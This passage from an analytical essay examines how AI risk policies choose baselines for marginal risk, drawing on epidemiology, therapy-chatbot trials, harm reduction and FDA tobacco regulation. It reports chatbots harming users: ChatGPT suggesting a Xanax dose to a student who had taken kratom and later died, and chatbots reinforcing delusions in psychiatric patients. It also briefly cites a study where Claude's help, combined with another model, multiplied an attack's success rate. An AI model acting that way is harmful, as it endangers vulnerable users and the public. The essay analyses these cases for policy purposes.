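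Meta's test has the same problem as the asbestos case. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither is unique, so under a literal reading both could stay below the threshold even though the attack would be impossible if neither model existed. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear exactly how Meta applies the test.

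Microsoft's baseline includes "currently available open-weights models", so it rises whenever someone releases a better open model. Amazon's wording could have the same effect, but only if "existing tools" includes other AI models, which the policy doesn't specify.

A policy can also account for models that don't exist yet. Koessler and colleagues warn against including the risk expected from competitors' future systems in a company's own estimates. Each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to, and their expectations would come true.

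### Laws and standards

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed 12 of these policies, note that new laws increasingly build them into reporting requirements. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework that explains how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice, and described the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

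The EU code doesn't require developers to apply its security commitment to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. This makes sense, because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether the code lets developers use competitors' models to justify weaker safety measures, such as refusals.

The code also allows a lighter assessment for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025 or have gone through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. The developer must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, and must have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. These conditions rule out using a reckless competitor's new model as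 the reference, which avoids some of the problems with comparing against the riskiest model available.

California's SB 53, unlike most company policies, distinguishes foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) from other public sources. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model provides if people can get substantially the same information from a public source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. A rival's chatbot doesn't count as an alternative source. For information, this baseline is close to an unaided one, and it doesn't change when another company releases a less careful model. The exclusion wouldn't cover an AI system that carries out a cyberattack itself, because that is more than providing information.

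SB 53 also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. This could be hard to judge for combinations like those Jones and colleagues tested. Claude had written only secure code, but its help made the success rate with Llama 2 70B more than ten times as high. New York's RAISE Act builds on California's approach, so the choice of baseline will matter there too.

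The US standards agency NIST emphasised marginal risk in its January 2025 draft guidance on the misuse of advanced models. Such guidance is voluntary, and a recommendation to assess marginal risk leaves most of the choice of baseline open unless it also specifies the baseline's date and which systems it includes.

### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to fix the baseline at a particular date. The eighth release in the earlier example would then show an increase of 114% instead of 10%. The Frontier Model Forum sees three drawbacks: a company that holds to an old standard could fall behind less careful rivals, it may be unable to continue doing so without common rules for the industry, and threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

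Evaluators could deal with the last problem by fixing only the AI part of the baseline at a chosen date. The control group in an uplift trial would have today's search engines, laboratory equipment and scientific papers, but no AI system released after that date. Cheaper equipment would help both groups, so the difference between them would still measure what newer AI had added. The first two problems are about competition, and better measurement can't solve them.

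A less demanding remedy is disclosure, which lets developers keep their preferred baseline. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state whether they are using a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline and reveal more about the factors that affect risk. A developer could report both comparisons, for example that a model raises risk 10% above that of the riskiest model available and 114% above the 2023 level. The first figure helps to show what this release changes, and the second shows how much risk has increased across the industry since 2023.

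Disclosure should continue after release, especially for open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a comparison at release can't establish how much harm a model could cause later, because other people can train it further and weaken its safeguards. It recommends setting explicit triggers for new evaluations and doing the most intensive testing on open models that surpass the best closed ones. That would be a reasonable way to set priorities, but if the best closed models are very dangerous, an open model just below them could be too.

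The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current standard across the industry, and share enough information for others to check that they comply. This would slow a decline in safeguards if "current standard" meant what most careful companies do, but would allow the same decline if it meant the weakest safeguards in use.

Dated baselines and disclosure show when total risk is rising but don't limit it, so a third remedy is to cap it. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The British nuclear industry uses numerical limits for each plant that don't depend on how safe other plants are. Ziosi and colleagues report that it treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

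A limit for each plant still lets the total grow with the number of plants, and the same would be true of a limit for each AI model. A cap on the total would have to cover all developers together. Suppose a government decided that the invented population, which suffers 40 harms a year without AI, should suffer no more than 60 with it. Developers could then add at most 20 harms a year between them. If the existing systems already added 15, a new system that added 10 would exceed the cap, however it compared with its rivals. Its developer would have to strengthen its safeguards, or existing developers would have to strengthen theirs.

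Someone would also have to measure the total and decide how to divide it, and no company can do this for its competitors. Williams and colleagues think gradual increases are more likely to go unnoticed if no regulator or other body monitors overall risk. Ziosi and colleagues list measuring accumulated risk as an open problem for developers, independent evaluators, standards bodies and intergovernmental organisations. Until they solve it, a cap would have to rely on rough estimates like those in the bioterrorism forecasts, where the plausible range for a single threat covered nearly two orders of magnitude.

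## How public-health assessment sets the comparison

Public-health researchers have spent decades estimating how much harm comes from one cause among many. They can't observe France without smoking, so they have to estimate how much less disease it would have. The estimate depends on what they assume in place of smoking, and they have had names for these options since the 1990s.

### Four minimums

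The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) is a recurring study of ill health and its causes in every country. It uses comparative risk assessment, which compares the disease a population has at its actual exposure to a risk with the disease it would have at some other exposure. *On the Comparable Quantification of Health Risks* (Murray and López, 1999) names four possible alternative exposures for this comparison.

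| Baseline | Exposure | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | The one with the lowest risk, whether or not anyone could achieve it | How much harm does this risk cause in total? |
| Plausible minimum | One that people can imagine reaching, even if it is unlikely soon | How much might we eventually prevent? |
| Feasible minimum | One that some population has already reached | How much would we prevent by matching that population? |
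| Cost-effective minimum | The one that would result from using every cost-effective measure | How much is worth preventing with what we have now? |

Researchers pick different minimums for different purposes. *Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene* used a plausible minimum for diarrhoea, in which everyone boils and filters their drinking water and washes their hands with soap, and more than 75% of each community has basic sanitation. *Population attributable risk of key modifiable risk factors associated with non-exclusive breastfeeding* used a feasible minimum for Nigeria because eliminating the risk factors was unrealistic. A Japanese study, *Adult Mortality Attributable to Preventable Risk Factors for Non-Communicable Diseases and Injuries*, reported results for both the theoretical minimum and the targets in clinical guidelines and a national health plan.

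Murray and López recommended the plausible minimum for future work, but the GBD uses the theoretical minimum. Forouzanfar, Afshin and colleagues (2016) write in *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment* that the theoretical minimum captures the largest amount of disease that a risk could account for. They attributed 57.8% of the world's deaths in 2015 to the risks they studied. That figure is a useful measure of how much these risks matter, but not of the share of deaths that a good government could prevent.

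The theoretical minimum is often zero, as it is for smoking. *Distribution of Major Health Risks* points out that zero makes no sense for cholesterol or body weight, so researchers have to find the healthiest level from evidence. Critics of the 2013 round disputed its optimum levels for blood pressure, cholesterol, salt and air pollution. The 2021 round, *Global burden and strength of evidence for 88 risk factors*, changed the minimum for 19 risks. The ideal standard for a chatbot has the same problem, because zero use isn't the safest level if a good chatbot helps people in distress.

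The GBD also distinguishes attributable burden, the disease a population has now because of past exposure, from avoidable burden, the future disease it could escape by changing exposure today. The two can differ greatly, because a heavy smoker who quits still has a raised risk of cancer for years. *Comparative quantification of health risks* illustrates this with a population that cuts a risk in half and avoids only part of the later disease. Similarly, someone who has withdrawn from friends during a year of talking to a companion chatbot won't get those friends back on the day the developer adds a safeguard. An estimate of the harm a chatbot has caused therefore doesn't show how much harm a new safeguard would prevent.

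### The potential impact fraction

The potential impact fraction is the share of cases that would disappear if exposure changed from its actual pattern to the chosen alternative. For exposures that fall into categories, the formula is:

PIF = (Σ PᵢRRᵢ − Σ P′ᵢRRᵢ) ÷ Σ PᵢRRᵢ

Pᵢ is the share of the population in category i now, and P′ᵢ is the share that would be in it under the alternative. RRᵢ is the relative risk, or how many times as likely the harm is for people in that category as for people with no exposure. When the alternative is the theoretical minimum, researchers call the result the population attributable fraction.

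Suppose that 30% of people use a chatbot that multiplies their risk of some harm by 1.5, and the other 70% have a multiplier of 1. (These figures are invented.) The average multiplier is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.15. If the population has 1,150 cases a year, the results are:

| What the users would have instead | Average multiplier | Share of cases due to the chatbot | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
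| No exposure (multiplier 1) | 1.00 | 13.0% | 150 |
| Another source with multiplier 1.2 | 1.06 | 7.8% | 90 |
| Another source with multiplier 2 | 1.30 | −13.0% | −150 |

For example, the second result is (1.15 − 1.06) ÷ 1.15 = 7.8%. In the last row, the chatbot prevents 150 cases a year, even though its users are 50% more likely to come to harm than people who use neither source.

None of the four minimums could produce that negative result, because each describes an exposure at least as safe as the present one. To find out what would happen if the chatbot disappeared, an evaluator has to ask what its users would do instead. *Model Choice for Quantitative Health Impact Assessment and Modelling* describes a version of comparative risk assessment in which the alternative is a policy proposal and the net effect on health can be positive or negative.

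The table also shows why "no exposure" in epidemiology differs from the unaided baseline, R(none). Under R(none), people still have search engines and online forums, some of which may be harmful. An epidemiologist who attributes 13.0% of cases to the chatbot assumes that nothing harmful replaces it.

If users would turn to a mixture of sources, the result depends on the average of those sources' multipliers, so the share of users who would move to a harmful source matters here as it does after a refusal.

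### What the calculation assumes

The result is only as accurate as the relative risks used to calculate it. The multiplier of 1.5 has to measure the effect of the chatbot itself. If users were already more likely to come to harm before they opened the app, the formula will overstate the harm the chatbot causes.

The multiplier for the alternative source also has to apply to the chatbot's users. Researchers might estimate it from people who already use a forum, who may differ from the chatbot's users. The calculation also assumes that the switch changes nothing else, including the risk to the 70% who don't use the chatbot. That assumption fails if, for instance, a crisis line becomes so busy with former chatbot users that other callers can't get through.

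Another mistake is to add up the shares of cases attributed to separate causes. A lonely person may use a chatbot late into the night, sleep badly and become depressed. Loneliness, the chatbot and poor sleep could each account for the same case, so their shares can add up to more than 100%. The 2021 GBD round uses 158 links between risks to correct for those that act through one another.

Its rules for evidence are strict too. The round added a new link between a risk and a disease only if the 95% interval for the relative risk excluded 1. It also applied a more conservative test to 211 links and rated the evidence for 131 of them as weak. Many familiar claims about diet and disease therefore rest on uncertain evidence, despite decades of research. It is unreasonable to expect a precise multiplier for chatbots, which are a few years old and change every few months.

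### How the control group changes a trial's answer

A randomised trial can deal with the first of these problems because chance decides who gets the chatbot. But the trial still needs a control group, and what that group receives is the baseline.

Suppose people's scores on a depression scale fall by 6 points, on average, after a month with a therapy chatbot. In an invented set of trials, the researchers could report any of these results:

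| Control group | Its improvement | Reported benefit of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Usual care | 4 points | 2 points |
| Self-help book | 5.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Human therapist | 8 points | −2 points |

People in a waiting-list control group receive the treatment after the trial ends. This design shows whether the chatbot is better than waiting, which is a reasonable comparison where people would otherwise have to wait. It doesn't show whether the conversation with the AI caused the improvement, since people may improve with any new treatment because they receive attention or expect to feel better. Usual care is whatever people would ordinarily receive, which can range from regular therapy to nothing. Comparison with an active control, such as a book or a therapist, shows whether the chatbot is better than another treatment.

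Furukawa, Noma and colleagues (2014), in *Waiting List May Be a Nocebo Condition in Psychotherapy Trials*, combined trials of therapy for depression and found that people on waiting lists did worse than people who received no treatment. One possible reason is that people promised help put off doing anything for themselves. If so, trials that compare a chatbot with a waiting list overstate how much the chatbot helps someone who isn't waiting for help.

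#### Therabot

The best-known trial of a generative AI therapist compared it with a waiting list. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by a team at Dartmouth College. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to wait.

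After four weeks, symptom scores among people with depression had fallen by an average of 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting group. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22 points. Anxiety and concerns about weight and eating also improved more with Therabot.

After four weeks, Therabot's users had improved by 3.5 points more than the waiting group, which is a large difference for a treatment that people can use at home. Quoting only the users' improvement would overstate Therabot's effect, because the waiting group improved 43% as much. The trial gives good evidence that Therabot is better than waiting, but no evidence about whether it is better than a therapist, a workbook or ChatGPT.

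Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations, a safeguard that most chatbots lack. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate answers, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested the chatbot and its supervisors together. It had no unsupervised group, so it can't show how much the supervision contributed.

#### Trials with active controls

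Trials that compare a chatbot with another treatment have produced less impressive results. Karkosz, Szymański and colleagues (2024) gave 81 people either a Polish chatbot called Fido or a self-help book (*Effectiveness of a Web-Based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot on Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms in Subclinical Young Adults*). Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them. A trial that small could easily miss a modest advantage for either treatment, and Fido was simpler than Therabot.

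*AI-Enabled Conversational Agent Increases Engagement With Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial, in which 540 people used either an app with generative AI or digital workbooks. People used the app more often and for longer than the workbooks, but the two groups' symptoms improved by similar amounts overall. If the researchers had compared the app with a waiting list instead, it might have looked like an effective treatment.

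A comparison with human therapists was less favourable still. Spytska (2025) studied 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukraine in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy*. Anxiety fell by 45–50% among those who saw a therapist and by 30–35% among those who used a chatbot called Friend. That would be a reason to prefer a therapist where one is available, but in a war zone with few therapists, the chatbot might still be much better than what most people would otherwise get.

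The wider evidence is limited. Rajan's opinion article *AI conversational agents as population health infrastructure* (2026) summarises a review of 43 studies of chatbots designed to change health behaviour. Results favoured the chatbot in 82% of comparisons, but only about a third showed a moderate or larger effect, and only about a third of the studies were randomised trials. The review covers everything from scripted programs to modern language models, so the 82% figure is weak evidence about any particular chatbot. Almost no study followed people for more than a few months.

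### Health advice and people's usual methods

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, chose a control group that resembles ordinary life. They gave 1,298 UK participants medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a sudden severe headache after a night out, and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the controls used a search engine or went straight to a health website.

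| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with the models were no better than the controls at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The controls' odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the people with a model named one, about 47% of the controls would have.

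An evaluator who had tested only the models would have expected them to help people a great deal. But people often left out important details, and the models sometimes suggested several conditions without making clear which was most likely. These problems were a bigger obstacle than gaps in the models' knowledge. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, the model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

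The biology trials found the same gap, with models alone often outscoring the novices who used them. A model's poor explanation is fortunate when someone wants to build a weapon, but it could kill someone who has a bleed in the brain.

The trial is a limited guide to current practice. The participants were healthy people imagining an illness, who might have been more careful about their own symptoms. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may produce better questions. The trial also had no group with safeguards removed, so it can't show whether the models' cautious behavior helped or hindered participants.

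The trial weakens a common objection to strict rules for health chatbots, which is that they could slow useful innovation in places where any accessible guidance is better than none. People with internet access rarely have no guidance at all, and the trial's controls, who had search engines, did at least as well without a chatbot. The comparison could come out the other way for someone who can't read a health website but can speak to a chatbot. Rajan responds to the objection by proposing light checks for low-stakes advice and stricter ones for subjects such as chronic illness and mental health crises.

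### Harm reduction

Harm-reduction services compare an intervention with what people would probably do without it. They accept that some people will do dangerous things and try to make those things less dangerous. For example, clinics give clean syringes to people who inject drugs, and community groups distribute naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. Giving someone a clean syringe looks risky compared with abstinence, but beneficial compared with the shared syringe they would otherwise use.

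The same reasoning applies when someone asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe to combine. *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, a commentary from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, argues that refusing all such questions drives people to less reliable sources. It proposes holding chatbots to the standard US doctors already follow. Doctors may not prescribe illegal drugs, but they may counsel patients who take them, and professional guidelines recommend that they do. A chatbot would explain how to test a drug for fentanyl, a powerful opioid, but not how to make methamphetamine. It would also refer people to addiction specialists so that it was not their only source of advice.

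Judging a drug answer this way doesn't make every answer acceptable. In May 2026, the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, sued OpenAI. Nelson had told ChatGPT that he had taken kratom, a plant-based drug, and asked about taking Xanax as well. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous but then suggested a dose of Xanax to use if his symptoms felt intense. He died hours later with kratom, Xanax and alcohol in his system. Someone following harm-reduction principles would have refused to suggest a dose, explained the danger and urged him to get medical help, which would have been better than either a flat refusal or the answer he received.

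#### Does safer-use advice encourage use?

Critics object that safety advice makes drug use seem normal, so more people try drugs or take them more often. This could cancel the benefit. Suppose 1,000 people plan to take a risky combination, and 20 of them overdose if a chatbot refuses to discuss it, but 15 do if it gives good safety advice. The advice prevents five overdoses, but only if the number of people who take the combination stays the same. If another 333 people tried it because of the advice and overdosed at the same rate as those who were advised, the total would be back to 20.

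Supporters reply that people who ask these questions have usually already decided to take the drug. They also point to decades of research on syringe programmes, which has generally found less disease without an increase in drug use. In the example, use would have to rise by a third to cancel the benefit, and there is little sign that syringe programmes have increased use by anywhere near that much.

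The evidence on naloxone is more divided. Some research links laws widening access to it to a 9–11% fall in opioid deaths. *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2022) found no overall fall in deaths, and more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts. One explanation it offers is risk compensation, meaning that people may have taken more risks because an overdose had become less likely to kill them. The result depends on comparing states that changed their laws at different times, often while fentanyl was spreading, and other researchers have disputed it.

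Neither body of research settles the question for chatbots. A syringe programme mainly serves people who already inject drugs, while a chatbot also answers curious 14-year-olds. The objection is therefore stronger for a general-purpose assistant than for a clinic. It is weakest when the question shows that the person has already taken something, as Nelson's did. Nobody appears to have measured whether people end up safer after a refusal or after harm-reduction advice, so the evidence does not support a confident claim for either policy.

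### Counting people who would never have used the product

US tobacco law requires regulators to consider the people harm reduction might draw into tobacco use as well as those it might help. Under the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, a company that wants to sell a new tobacco product usually has to show that doing so is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must consider the whole population, weighing the chance that existing users will stop using tobacco against the chance that non-users will start.

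This means that one product has several baselines at once. Suppose a cigarette smoker suffers 10 units of harm and an e-cigarette user suffers 1. A company introduces an e-cigarette, with these invented results:

| People who take up the e-cigarette | What they would have done otherwise | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 smokers | Kept smoking | −900 |
| 50 smokers | Quit completely | +50 |
| 300 non-users | Used no tobacco | +300 |
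| Total | | −550 |

The e-cigarette reduces total harm by 550 units, although two of the three groups are worse off. If about 60 of the 300 new users later moved on to cigarettes, the benefit would disappear. Even a well-run study of smokers alone would miss this.

When a company wants to advertise a product as less harmful than cigarettes, the FDA must make further comparisons. It has to consider whether people who would otherwise have quit smoking will switch to the product instead. It must also compare the product with approved medicines for quitting, such as nicotine patches. A product can be safer than cigarettes and still be a poor choice for someone who would have quit with a patch.

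The law also has a route with a fixed baseline. A company can show that its product is substantially equivalent to one on the US market on 15 February 2007, or to a later product that the FDA has already accepted as equivalent. The fixed date limits how far standards can drift, and a dated baseline would do the same for AI models. However, small changes could still build up through a chain of accepted products.

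The FDA has also compared sweet-flavoured e-cigarettes with tobacco-flavoured ones. Because sweet flavours attract teenagers, it looked for evidence that they helped adult smokers more. Companies complained that the agency had changed its requirements without warning, but the Supreme Court largely sided with the agency in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). Comparing a product with and without one feature resembles comparing an AI system with and without one safeguard.

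A regulator could apply the same test to companion chatbots. The three groups would be people who would otherwise use something worse, those who would see a therapist or a friend, and those who would be fine without any of these. Supporters tend to describe the first group and critics the other two. The net effect depends on the size of each group, which a trial of volunteers can't measure because they have already decided to use a chatbot. The test is also easier to apply to tobacco because scientists know how much harm cigarettes do, whereas the multiplier for a companion chatbot could be above or below 1.

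### What population data can show

Data from large populations can show how many people use chatbots for support. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*, found that 13.1% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had done so. This proportion is the P in the potential impact fraction. The relative risk is much harder to estimate, because people who are already distressed seek chatbots out.

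Invented figures show how the raw comparison can mislead. Suppose that distressed people are six times as likely to come to harm as others, and that 25% of chatbot users but only 10% of non-users are distressed. If the chatbot has no effect, the average risk, relative to people who are not distressed, is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 6 = 2.25 for users and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 for non-users. Users therefore appear to be 1.5 times as likely to come to harm. If 30% of people use the chatbot, the formula would wrongly attribute 13.0% of cases to it.

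If the chatbot cut each user's risk by a fifth, users' average risk would be 1.8. They would still be 20% more likely than non-users to come to harm, so the chatbot would look dangerous even though it protects them.

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people and found that the odds of at least moderate depression were about 30% higher among daily users of generative AI, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and income. AI use could contribute to depression, depression could lead people to use AI, or something else, such as unemployment, could cause both. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

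Even a randomised trial can leave the effect of chatbot use unclear if it doesn't randomise use itself. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks and randomly varied whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. People who chose to use it more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so this finding has the same weakness as a survey. The trial also couldn't show whether people would have been less lonely without a chatbot, because everyone in it had one.

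Medical records can identify cases that surveys miss. For *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (2026), Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients and found 38 whose notes suggested that a chatbot had made things worse, for example by reinforcing delusions. Doctors don't usually ask about chatbots, so the true number is probably higher. The records can't show how many of the 38 would have become ill anyway, or how many other patients stayed well because a chatbot had helped them.

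National suicide statistics are too coarse to show whether chatbots are safe or dangerous. About 49,000 people die by suicide in the United States each year. If 10% of people used chatbots that raised their risk by a tenth, the formula would attribute about 1% of those deaths to chatbots, or nearly 500 a year. That would be a serious harm, but other causes can change the total by more than that. It rose by about 1,300 between 2021 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

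Following the same people over time could give better evidence, because researchers would know who was distressed before they started using a chatbot. Researchers could also compare places that gain or lose access at different times, as they did with Italy's ban on ChatGPT. These methods need many participants and detailed records from developers.

### Replacing care or filling its absence

van Kolfschooten and Petročnik (2026), in *Emerging shadow health systems*, warn that health chatbots could create a two-tier system. People with good access to doctors can use a chatbot as a first step and then check its advice. People without that access may have to rely on the chatbot alone, and have fewer chances to find out that it is wrong. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI, so both groups are probably very large.

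People who would otherwise see a professional need a different baseline from people who would otherwise have no help. Suppose that, compared with no help, a chatbot lowers the risk of some harm by 10% and professional care lowers it by 30%. Using the chatbot instead leaves the first group worse off and the second better off. If a share c of users would otherwise have received professional care, the average risk without the chatbot is 1 − 0.3c times the risk with no help. With the chatbot it is 0.9 times, so the two are equal when c is one third. The chatbot therefore reduces total harm if fewer than a third of its users would otherwise have received professional care, and increases it if more would have.

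Given how few people with mental health disorders receive effective treatment, the share who give up good care for a chatbot could well be below a third in most countries. A share that low favours the chatbot in this example, but only because the example assumes the chatbot helps. A chatbot that raised the risk by 10% would harm people in both groups, and might do the most damage among those with nobody to correct it. Scarce care is a reason both to use a less demanding baseline for deployment and to check the chatbot's safety more carefully.

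A chatbot can also lead people to care. *Closing the Accessibility Gap to Mental Health Treatment With a Personalized Self-Referral Chatbot* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) studied a chatbot that helps people refer themselves for talking therapy in England. Referrals rose by 15% at services that introduced it and by 6% at similar services that didn't. The chatbot was built only to get people into treatment, so the result may not apply to one whose maker profits when people keep talking to it. But the study measured whether people reached a professional, which most studies of therapy and companion chatbots don't.
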